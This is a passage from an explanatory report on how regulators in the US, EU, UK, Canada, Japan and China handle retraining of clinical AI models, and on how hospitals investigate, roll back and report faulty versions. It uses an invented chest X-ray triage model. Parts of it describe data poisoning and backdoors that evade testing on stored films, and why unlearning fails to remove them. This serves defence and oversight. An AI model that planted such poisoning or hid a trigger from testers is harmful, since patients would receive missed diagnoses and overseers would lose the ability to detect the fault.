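The rules for commercial devices do not fit well when a teaching hospital builds a model and uses it on its own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress should create a separate framework for such models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarises his proposal as a law that would neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

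A separate framework for academic hospitals could make useful retraining easier. An academic hospital has its own patients' records, can often check a model's results against later diagnoses, and does not have to make one version work for hundreds of other hospitals. But the same hospital might train the model, approve it and treat the patients, so nobody outside would necessarily notice a weak test or a mislabelled dataset. It would also be as exposed to tampering by insiders as a commercial manufacturer. A lighter approval process would need to keep the version records, fixed acceptance limits and independent review that make a faulty change detectable. It would also need rules for hospitals that share their models with others.

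## When a changed model needs approval in Europe and elsewhere

In the European Union, a manufacturer hires a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to check products against EU law, rather than applying to a central agency like the FDA. The notified body applies the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) or, for software that interprets tests on blood and other samples, the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR). From 2 August 2028, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) will also require many medical devices to meet the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act has its own test for when a changed product needs a new review, so a retrained model will be subject to two tests.

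### Review under the device regulations

Manufacturers can certify most of the lowest-risk devices themselves. Most AI devices are in a higher class and need a notified body to certify them, according to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025). The invented triage model would need this too.

Under Annex IX of the MDR, a change to an approved device needs the notified body's approval if it could affect the device's safety and performance or the conditions for its use. Retraining a model could nearly always affect its performance. The European test is broader than the American test for 510(k) devices, which covers only changes that could "significantly" affect safety or effectiveness.

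However, that rule applies to devices whose technical file gets a full review, which are mainly the riskiest ones. For most devices in the middle classes, IIa and IIb, the notified body checks the manufacturer's quality system and a sample of its files. The sample includes at least one device from each group in Class IIb and one from each broader category in Class IIa. These manufacturers must report planned substantial changes to their quality system or their range of devices. Outside review of a particular retraining can therefore depend on the device's class and the manufacturer's contract with its notified body.

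### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act treats a medical AI product as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. High-risk products must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. A conformity assessment checks that a product meets these requirements, and the manufacturer must repeat it after a "substantial modification".

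Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the product's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces one of the Act's explanatory notes, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

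Retraining is harder to classify. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a company that regularly retrains a recruitment tool on the latest twelve months of job applications. The type of data and the tool's purpose stay the same, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. It is unclear whether such a shift is enough to require new approval. It is also unclear whether approval is needed if the company lowers the tool's cut-off score or the vendor switches to a newer foundation model. A hospital could face all three questions with a clinical model.

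Schnurr recommends official lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, like those MDCG has published for some software changes under device law. The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification but had not done so as of June 2026. Schnurr wrote the paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in predictable rules, but patients would also benefit from clearer ones.

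When a modified product needs a new conformity assessment, general EU guidance on product rules lets the manufacturer reuse tests and documents for anything the modification did not affect. This works well for a new user interface but is less helpful for a retrained neural network, because training can adjust every weight and the manufacturer has to run tests to find out what stayed the same.

### Changes planned at the first assessment

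Manufacturers can avoid a new assessment by planning later changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, paragraph 4 covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the manufacturer determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

The triage model does not continue to learn. Its manufacturer retrains it in-house and releases a locked version, so on a literal reading the exemption doesn't apply. But the definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23) has much the same effect as the exemption, because it leaves out any change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. Schnurr likewise concludes that a maker's recalibration of a hospital risk model under a change plan is probably not a substantial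 modification.

MDCG advises that a change planned in this way should not count as a change to the certified device under the MDR or IVDR either, so one plan would satisfy both sets of rules. But the guidance is not legally binding, and the exemption it relies on is in the AI Act, not in the device regulations. A cautious manufacturer would get its notified body's agreement in writing.

The EU also has little guidance on what a plan should contain. MDCG asks for clearly specified changes, a detailed description of expected initial performance, and methods for validating and managing later changes. In 2025 it expected future EU guidance to build on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators.

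### Poisoning, suppliers and hospitals

The AI Act addresses tampering with training more directly than American law does. Article 15(5) requires technical measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components, such as a foundation model). MDCG applies this duty to the preparation of training and test data, and lists training datasets and trained models among the assets to secure.

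Article 15(5) should cover someone who relabels films in a hospital's archive, a case that the American statute leaves unclear. But it does not prescribe a particular check, and the words "where appropriate" leave room for argument about how much a manufacturer has to do. Signed version records and the searches for poisoned data described earlier would be good evidence of compliance.

The duty could also affect whether a change needs approval. If the triage model's manufacturer starts buying labels from a contractor with weak access controls, the manufacturer would be less able to detect poisoning. That affects compliance with a requirement for high-risk systems, so the change could be a substantial modification even if the retrained model scores as well as before.

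When a model is built on another company's work, the amended Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the device manufacturer and the supplier. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the manufacturer needs to comply, and a party that breaks this rule can be fined. This gives a small device company more leverage than the master file in the FDA's discussion paper, which would be voluntary. However, the European rule does not expressly require the supplier to give notice of updates or keep an old version available, so the manufacturer would still have to negotiate those terms.

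Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act and takes on the provider's duties. MDCG equates the provider with a device's manufacturer. A hospital that fine-tuned a purchased triage model on its own images could therefore become the provider. The original manufacturer would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and allow access for testing.

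A model that a hospital builds and uses only within its own institution does not need assessment by a notified body if it meets the MDR's conditions for in-house devices. The AI Act therefore does not class it as high-risk. MDCG acknowledges that such models carry risks and plans further guidance. For now, the EU has the same gap in outside scrutiny that concerns American experts who want a separate framework for academic hospitals.

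### Dates, older devices and missing standards

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready in time. The rules apply sooner, from 2 December 2027, to AI systems on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which may include some medical devices. For all other devices, whether a retrained version needs review depends only on the device regulations until August 2028.

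If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a particular type and model by then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules. This replaces a stricter reading in MDCG's 2025 guidance, which would have applied the rules to each unit sold after the deadline. If the manufacturer significantly changes the design, the exemption ends and it must comply in full. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, which could matter a great deal if public hospitals count as public authorities.

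The exemption could discourage a manufacturer from retraining an old model that misses too many collapsed lungs, because the improved version might have to meet the new rules. The regulation leaves unclear whether retraining alone is a significant change of design when the model's architecture stays the same. A clear answer from the Commission would help more than most of the guidance it has promised.

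A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for a particular law, is generally presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. While these standards are missing, each manufacturer and its notified body must work out for themselves how much accuracy or resistance to poisoning is enough. The July 2026 regulation requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together, but sets no deadline for finishing them. It also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on combining the two sets of rules by 1 August 2027, and notified bodies for devices to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

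### The triage model's retrainings in Europe

The table shows how these rules apply to three invented versions. The AI Act column is for a manufacturer that included its change plan in an initial assessment under the Act.

| Version | United States | EU device regulations | AI Act from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, which misses the plan's limit on lost sensitivity | Outside the plan; probably needs a new 510(k) | Could affect performance, so probably needs review | Outside the planned limits; probably a substantial modification |
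| Later version with more bedside films, which meets every limit | Manufacturer can release it under the plan | May need review, unless the notified body follows MDCG's advice on planned changes | Probably not a substantial modification |
| Version that also flags fluid around the lungs | Needs a new 510(k) | Needs review, because the intended purpose changes | Substantial modification |

The main difference is that American law has a specific provision for change plans, so the manufacturer can release the second version as soon as it meets the plan's conditions. In Europe, the manufacturer has no such provision to rely on before August 2028, and might have to wait for a notified body to review the second version even though it is better than the one patients are getting.

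A model that went on sale before August 2028 has never had an initial assessment under the AI Act, so its manufacturer has had no chance to include planned changes in one. The first retraining that counts as a significant design change would trigger a full assessment, even if the FDA had authorised the same retraining years earlier. The manufacturer could use that assessment to submit a plan for later versions.

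### Small permitted changes that add up

Critics can object that if a plan exempts each small change from review, twenty such changes together might produce a model that no notified body would have accepted. The earlier example, in which ten approvals each allowed sensitivity to fall by one percentage point, shows how this could happen.

The AI Act compares a changed system with the one the notified body originally assessed, not with last year's version. Schnurr notes that even planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. If a triage model started at 92% sensitivity and the plan allowed a total loss of three percentage points, the twentieth version could not fall below 89% without a new assessment, however small the latest change was. Notified bodies also audit manufacturers at least once a year under the MDR, so they can regularly ask for this comparison.

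This reply is convincing only if the plan limits the total loss in performance across releases, because "minor" losses allowed in each release could add up. If each version were compared only with a fixed starting point, the model could also lose any later improvements. The plan should therefore require each new version to be acceptable against every version approved before it, as in the strict rules that Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated.

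A permitted change to one product can also affect another. Schnurr describes a hospital with linked systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and System C uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. System A's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan to make it more accurate for elderly patients. System C now receives scores with a different distribution from the one its maker tested, so it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. For example, if patients moved into a lower risk group, their alarms might sound later.

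Comparing System A with its own earlier versions would not reveal this. The AI Act partly addresses the problem by requiring manufacturers to monitor their products after release and, where relevant, to examine how they interact with other AI systems. MDCG calls this the Act's major change to monitoring. But the hospital is probably the only party that knows how its systems are connected, so it should tell each vendor which other products use the output of that vendor's system, and test the connected systems together before accepting an update.

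### One set of rules or two

MedTech Europe, the trade association for device makers, wants a single route to market through the MDR and IVDR. It argues that manufacturers already manage risk, document changes and monitor their products under those laws, and that a second set of requirements adds cost and delay without making patients safer. Notified bodies would also have to learn and apply both sets of requirements.

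Product laws in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I apply alongside the Act's high-risk rules. For products in Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the relevant requirements apply through their own product laws. In March 2026 the European Parliament backed moving the Section A laws to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* reports. Disagreement over this annex then delayed a deal that the negotiators had expected in April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final text moved only the machinery law to Section B.

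The European Parliament and Council argue in the AI Act's introductory notes that the Act complements product law without duplicating it, because it deals with risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. MDCG points out that the MDR and IVDR do not explicitly address such risks. Manufacturers can combine much of the work of complying with the AI Act and the device regulations, using one set of technical documents, one quality system and one assessment.

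The legislators are right about poisoning, where the AI Act has a specific duty and the device regulations have only general security requirements. MedTech Europe's case is stronger on changes to a model. Most retrainings that meet one definition of a change that needs review will also meet the other, but a manufacturer will have to document its answer to both. A single route would not necessarily remove the protection against poisoning, because the Commission could write the AI Act's main requirements into the device regulations, as it must do for the machinery law by August 2028.

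A compromise in the July regulation may reduce the overlap. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that manufacturers can disregard the matching AI Act requirement. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the rule on poisoning. It does not cover Article 43, so the Commission cannot use it to abolish the separate reassessment after a substantial modification. The Commission could only narrow that duty indirectly, by reducing the number of requirements a change might affect.

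The dispute continues. The Commission has separately proposed a revision of the MDR and IVDR, published by the Council of the EU, that would move both regulations to Section B. Devices remain under both regimes unless the Parliament and Council adopt it. In November 2026, a conference panel was still calling for a more streamlined framework, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

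### The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and China

In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published five guiding principles for PCCPs. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. "Bounded" means the changes stay within the device's original intended use, so none of the three regulators would expect a plan to cover the version that also flags fluid. The principles are not law, and one regulator's authorisation of a plan has no automatic effect in the other two countries.

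Britain is still developing its policy. In March 2026, the MHRA presented PCCPs to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026) describe them in much the same terms as the FDA does. The commission published its recommendations in September, with a chapter on regulating products throughout their life. These are advice to the government, which will respond separately, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

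In Canada, a manufacturer needs an amended licence before it makes a significant change to a device in one of the two highest risk classes. Under guidance that Health Canada issued in 2025, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its licence application and then make the planned changes without amending the licence. Canada would probably treat the later version of the triage model, trained on more bedside films, much as the United States does.

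Japan has had a similar route since 2020, under a scheme called IDATEN. After the authorities review a manufacturer's plan for improving a device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes by notifying the authorities instead of applying for a new approval.

In China, the need for approval depends on what caused the change. A 2022 guideline from the country's device regulator separates updates to the algorithm from updates that come only from new training data. An algorithm update is usually major and needs a new registration decision before release. A data update is major only if the model's measured performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version.

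This rule is easier to apply than the European definition. It also compares each new version with the registered one, so small losses are less likely to add up unnoticed. But whether a change needs review depends on the size of the test. Version 3.2's loss was statistically significant on 1,000 films but would not have been on 500, so if the regulator accepted the smaller test, the manufacturer could release the worse model without review. The rule would also require review of a significant improvement, even though it helped patients.

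## Finding the cause of a fault, rolling back and reporting it

A faulty version of a model can pass its manufacturer's tests and a regulator's review, so the hospital may be the first to see the errors. How soon it sees them depends mainly on how common the disease is and how many diagnoses follow-up tests confirm.

### How long a fault takes to show

At the invented hospital, the retrained triage model misses 24 of 200 collapsed lungs a month instead of 16. That increase of 8 is about two standard errors, where one standard error is 3.8 (the square root of 200 × 0.08 × 0.92). The hospital can detect the increase after one month if later scans or notes confirm all 200 diagnoses, but if they confirm only a tenth, it needs ten months to collect 200 confirmed cases.

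Even then, the hospital has only about a 50% chance of noticing, because the number of misses will often fall a little below 24. For a 90% chance of exceeding two standard errors, it needs about 560 confirmed cases. That takes almost three months if every case is confirmed and more than two years if only a tenth are. A lower alarm limit would trigger sooner but cause more false alarms. The limit of two standard errors already produces roughly one false alarm every three years per model, or about one a month in a hospital that monitors 30 models.

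Larger faults show up much sooner. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) gives the example of a sepsis model whose sensitivity drops from 0.85 to 0.60. With only 25 confirmed cases, that drop would be about three and a half standard errors. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning takes 6 to 12 months to detect. That is therefore plausible for a small loss of sensitivity with few confirmed cases, but much too long for a large loss in a common disease.

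In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand recommend monitoring a model's accuracy after its introduction. Some useful signals are available before any diagnosis is confirmed. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide to suppliers lists how often users override the model, how its confidence scores are distributed and whether its inputs have changed. If the triage model's specificity fell from 90% to 85%, for example, false alarms would rise from about 33 to 49 a day, which staff could notice almost immediately.

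The actual fault in the example would not show up this way, because the number of alerts hardly changes. A better early signal would be the number of unflagged films on which a radiologist reports a collapsed lung, which is available within hours or days. But this count leaves out patients whom both the model and the radiologist missed. If radiologists overlook such films as often as they did in the sham-AI experiment, the hospital would see only five or six of the eight extra misses a month.

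### Locating the fault

Before anyone tries a repair, the hospital and manufacturer should copy the weights, settings and logs. An engineer who reinstalls the software to see whether that helps may overwrite the only evidence that someone replaced a file. The investigation can then proceed in this order:

1. Compare the hashes of the installed weights, image-processing code and settings with those of the approved version. A mismatch may explain the fault at once.
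2. Run the old and new versions on stored test films and on all confirmed cases since the errors began.
3. If both versions do badly on the recent cases, look for drift, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients.
4. If only the new version does badly, test the saved builds between the two to find where the fault entered.
5. Retrain with the old and new data, code and settings, swapping one at a time.

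If both versions do well on the recent cases, the fault is probably outside the model. For example, the hospital's software may be preparing the films differently, or alerts may not be reaching the radiologists' screens.

The second step has to include every confirmed case, because rerunning only the misses gives a misleading result. For example, two equally good versions might each miss 80 of 1,000 collapsed lungs, with 40 misses in common. An investigator who ran the old version on only the new version's 80 misses would find that it caught half of them, and could wrongly blame the update.

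Testing a model on stored films cannot rule out a backdoor. In Tamang's chest X-ray experiment, models trained with 1% poisoned images classified 86.9% of ordinary test images correctly, against 86.6% for clean models, although the trigger nearly always worked. With 10% poisoned, average accuracy fell to 75.6%, but it varied widely between runs. The investigator should also rerun the exact files that the model misread, because a fresh export could crop or compress the image and remove the trigger.

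The fourth step is quick if the manufacturer kept its internal builds. Suppose it saved 15 between versions 3.1 and 3.2. Testing the middle build shows which half of the sequence contains the harmful change, and repeating this finds the change in four tests. The method assumes that a single change caused the fault. If sensitivity fell a little with each build, there is no single change to find, and noise in the test could easily hide a small loss and lead the search into the wrong half.

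The fifth step starts with the threshold because changing it requires no retraining. The threshold is an unlikely cause at the invented hospital, since a general drop in scores would probably have reduced the 980 false alarms as well. Each of the other swaps needs several training runs, because a different random seed alone can change the result.

Sometimes two changes cause a fault only in combination, so no single swap reproduces it. For instance, new labelling software might misread a phrase that only radiologists at the newly added hospital use. In such cases, the investigator can start from the faulty version's recipe and restore one old part at a time. In this example, restoring either the old software or the old set of films would remove the fault.

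A device company that uses a foundation model through a supplier's interface can do little of this except rerun its stored questions on the old version, if the supplier still offers that version.

### Tracing an error to training examples

Swapping the data might show that the fault comes from the new hospital's 6,300 films, but not which ones. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The most direct method is to remove one film, retrain the model and see whether its score for a missed case changes. Repeating this for every film in version 3.2's training set would take 41,200 training runs.

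Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining. For a training film z and a missed case t, the formula is:

influence = −g(t) · H⁻¹g(z)

Here g is a film's gradient, a list of how the loss on that film would change if each weight increased slightly. H describes how the gradients for the whole training set change as the weights change. A large positive result suggests that the training film made the error worse. A simpler method, TracIn, takes copies of the weights saved during training, multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients for each copy, and adds the results. A strongly negative total suggests that learning from the training film pushed the model away from the right answer on the missed case.

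These estimates are not very reliable. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2020 that influence functions were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones, and most image classifiers are deep. Bad examples can also hide one another's influence. If 250 mislabelled films all cause the same error, removing one leaves 249 that still cause it, so each film appears to have little effect.

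A radiologist can still use the ranking to decide which films to check first. To test whether the suspect films caused the fault, the manufacturer can retrain the model without them and, for comparison, retrain it separately without the same number of randomly chosen films. If the errors disappear only when the suspect films are removed, that is much stronger evidence than the ranking alone that those films caused the fault.

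### Telling tampering from an accident

An investigator who finds 250 wrongly labelled films cannot tell from the labels why they are wrong. The best evidence of the cause usually comes from records outside the model.

| Evidence | Suggests an accident | Suggests tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the installed weights | Matches an internal build that staff released by mistake | Matches no build the manufacturer made |
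| Label changes | All follow one rule in a logged script | One account made them without an assigned task |
| Access logs | Complete | Entries are missing for the period when the labels changed |
| Timing | Changes coincide with a planned software update | Changes were made while the account's owner was away |

None of these signs is conclusive, so several independent signs are more convincing than one. A damaged download also produces an unknown hash, and an honest contractor may correct labels without recording the task. An intruder who stole a technician's password could work during that technician's normal hours.

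The investigation may take weeks, so the hospital has to decide what to do in the meantime. If tampering is a serious possibility, the hospital should cut off the suspect data source and replace the passwords and keys that could give access to the model. It should also check other products that share the same data or foundation model. These steps cause some disruption if the fault was accidental, but ignoring a real intruder could let them alter the repaired version.

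### Rolling back or restricting the model

The hospital often has to choose a temporary remedy before it knows the cause. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises suspending a system if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of keeping it running. For a triage model, this advice could favour keeping a faulty version running for a few days. Version 3.2 leaves 24 collapsed lungs a month in the ordinary queue, but without a model all 200 would wait there. However, switching it off would remove the false reassurance that a missing alert can give a radiologist. If the hospital suspects tampering, it should switch the model off, because the 88% sensitivity may not hold for the next patient.

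Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, is usually the quickest way to keep the service running. The Council warns that it is harder for AI than for ordinary software and recommends a shortened revalidation of the old version in current conditions. Rollback can be unsafe for several reasons:

- The threshold may belong to the newer version. A clinic in Codlin and colleagues' study that had raised its threshold to 0.480 for the new weights would miss more tuberculosis if it restored the old weights alone.
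- The hospital may have changed its scanners or image processing since it last used the old version.
- The update may have fixed a security flaw or a weakness in one group of patients.
- The poisoned films may already have been in the old version's training data.

Rollback also brings back old errors. In the comparison on 1,000 collapsed lungs, returning to version 3.1 would catch 60 cases that version 3.2 missed but miss 40 that version 3.2 caught. Clinicians need to know about a rollback, as they do about an update, because the model will miss different cases.

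The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide says that before a system returns to use, the organisation must find and fix the root cause and test the model against its original benchmarks and on data typical of the incident period. Applying the root-cause requirement literally to a rollback could keep version 3.1 switched off for weeks even if it worked well. It makes more sense to find and fix the root cause before version 3.2 or its successor returns, but to restore version 3.1 once it passes tests on recent films and the investigators have ruled out poisoning in its data.

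If no earlier version is safe, the hospital may be able to restrict its use of the faulty one. If the loss is confined to bedside films, as in the earlier example, the hospital could stop using version 3.2 on them. This works only if software can reliably recognise the affected films, so it would not work for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

The last resort is to work without the model. The governance guide requires each clinical system to have a written manual procedure that is tested at least once a year. It also warns that staff may lose the skill to do the work unaided, a risk that grows the longer a model runs well.

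### Retraining and unlearning

A lasting repair usually means training a new version on corrected data, then testing it and obtaining any approval it needs. This is the most dependable option if the manufacturer has found nearly all the bad examples. Goel and colleagues showed in 2024 that even retraining from scratch without the known bad examples could fail when most of the manipulated data had not been found. A manufacturer that finds and deletes only 50 of 250 mislabelled films may therefore see little improvement.

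Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which remove the effect of particular examples without starting again. One of these, SISA, by Bourtoule and colleagues, divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. To remove an example such as an X-ray film, the developer retrains only the model that used it.

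SISA removes the film's effect completely, but the manufacturer must have planned for it before training. How much retraining it avoids depends on where the bad films are. If all 250 are in one of ten parts, the manufacturer retrains one model, but if they are scattered across all ten, it retrains every model. Dividing the data can also reduce accuracy because each model learns from fewer films.

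Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished weights instead. A developer might train the model briefly to increase its loss on the bad examples, or continue training it only on good ones. In 2024, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several such methods on image classifiers and language models that they had poisoned in different ways. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. Some of them had looked effective in privacy tests, which measure whether an outsider can tell that a model was trained on a particular record.

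One likely reason, at least for backdoors, is that clean examples do not contradict what the model learned about the trigger. Goel and colleagues did have limited success with one method that dampens the weights most closely tied to the bad examples, even when they had identified only a small portion of those examples. That is promising, but it does not justify returning a poisoned clinical model to use, because nobody can test whether the backdoor is gone without knowing the trigger.

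### Patients affected by the faulty version

Repairing a model does not help patients it has already missed. The governance guide asks hospitals to establish which patients the fault may have affected, which decisions relied on the faulty model and how long the fault lasted. If a new version caused the fault, this period starts when the hospital installed it, which may be months before the first complaint. Drift has no clear starting date, so the hospital has to estimate one from past results.

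Suppose version 3.2 ran for three months and left about 26,500 films unflagged. Rereading them all would take radiologists away from current patients. The hospital could instead run version 3.1 on these films and reread those it flags, starting with any whose original report does not mention a collapsed lung. This would find most of the new errors, but not the cases both versions missed. If both versions might have been trained on the same poisoned data, a model from another company would be a better choice.

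How much patients gain from rereading past images depends on the disease. A collapsed lung from three months ago has probably healed or already led to a diagnosis, so rereading would mostly help to explain past complications. An overlooked lung nodule could still be growing, and finding it could change the patient's treatment. If the model may have missed nodules, the hospital should start the review before it knows the cause of the fault.

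The hospital should tell clinicians about the fault as soon as it has good reason to suspect it, and explain which X-rays the model is unreliable on. Patients whose diagnosis or treatment may have changed should hear from someone who knows their case and can arrange follow-up. Writing to everyone who had an X-ray would reach people sooner, but it would worry thousands who were not affected. A reasonable compromise is to contact patients as the review identifies them, and to send a wider notice if waiting for the review would put others at risk.

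### Reporting the fault

The manufacturer and the hospital may each have to report the incident, under rules with different triggers and deadlines.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device reporting, 21 CFR Part 803 | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health |
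| US device reporting, 21 CFR Part 803 | Hospital | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US corrections and removals, 21 CFR Part 806 | Manufacturer | A correction or removal made to reduce a risk to health, which could include a rollback | 10 working days |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Manufacturer | Serious incidents, including those that might have led to serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat |
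| EU AI Act, Article 73, as it applies to medical devices | Manufacturer, as provider | Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | Usually 15 days |

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act is narrower for medical devices than for other high-risk AI systems, because deaths and serious harm to health are reported under the device regulations instead. It could still cover a model that repeatedly missed disease in one ethnic group, since that might breach laws against discrimination. For most devices, the article will apply only from August 2028, when the high-risk rules take effect.

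It is not obvious when a missed diagnosis becomes reportable. A model with 92% sensitivity should miss 8% of cases, so one miss does not prove a malfunction. But if the miss rate rises to 12% and stays there, the device no longer performs as its manufacturer specified. European law also requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in certain less serious incidents, which may fit this kind of fault better than a rule about single events. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the American system, which grew out of rules for hardware, has no suitable category for problems such as drift or poor performance in one group.

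Under European rules, a manufacturer must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could interfere with later findings about the cause. Engineers investigating a fault should therefore run their experiments on copies.

Hospitals can use contracts to get earlier warnings from manufacturers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's supplier guide suggests notice within 2 to 24 hours, depending on severity. When law or contract requires notice of tampering or data poisoning, the council's governance guide allows up to 72 hours. The hypothetical hospital would read about 1,000 films in 72 hours, including 20 that show a collapsed lung, so the shorter limit is better for a model that handles emergencies.

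### What recalls and incident reports reveal

In the United States, a recall can mean removing a device or correcting it where it is, for example with a software update. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) found 162 recalls among 878 AI devices with 510(k) clearance. Software design was the recorded cause of 68, and manufacturers were still investigating another 37. Changes to software, processes, suppliers or labels caused 11, or 7%, compared with 5% of recalls for 510(k) devices in general. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance.

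Seven of the 11 involved a software change, but the categories do not show whether any of these changes involved retraining a model. None of the categories covers training data, labels or weights, so a manufacturer could record a fault in the training labels under "software design". *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts recalls by cause and includes a category for changes after release, but this category is also too broad to identify retraining. None of these studies identifies a recall that resulted from a training error or from releasing the wrong version of a model. Such recalls may have happened, but the public records rarely contain enough detail to recognise them.

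Other studies confirm that software problems are common. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 113 recalls of 40 devices. Of these recalls, 85 were for software issues such as wrong drug doses and scans that were lost or sent to multiple patients. Staff can see most of these failures. A small loss of sensitivity is much harder to notice, so recall figures probably underrepresent it.

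Recalls often come without earlier public warnings. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues identified, 22 had no matching report in either the FDA's adverse event database or the safety notices of 18 European countries. In the benefit-risk study, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no adverse event report. Half of the recalls in Ren and colleagues' study came more than 458 days after authorisation, and a quarter more than 1,092 days after. These intervals do not measure how long the faults lasted, because a later update may have introduced the fault.

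Adverse event reports are a poor guide to what went wrong. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, and fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. Manufacturers classified two events as deaths, but according to both descriptions, the device was not responsible. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 298 also lacked the date.

A missing date makes a model change especially hard to investigate, because nobody can use the release history to work out which version was running. Babic and colleagues did not include the software version among the four fields they checked for missing information, and Chen and colleagues did not count how many recalls named a version. The version number should often be available, because American rules require device software that users download to include it in its product identifier. A hospital could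 copy that number into its report. If the hospital also included the hash of the model's weights, the manufacturer could confirm that the hospital was running the approved file.
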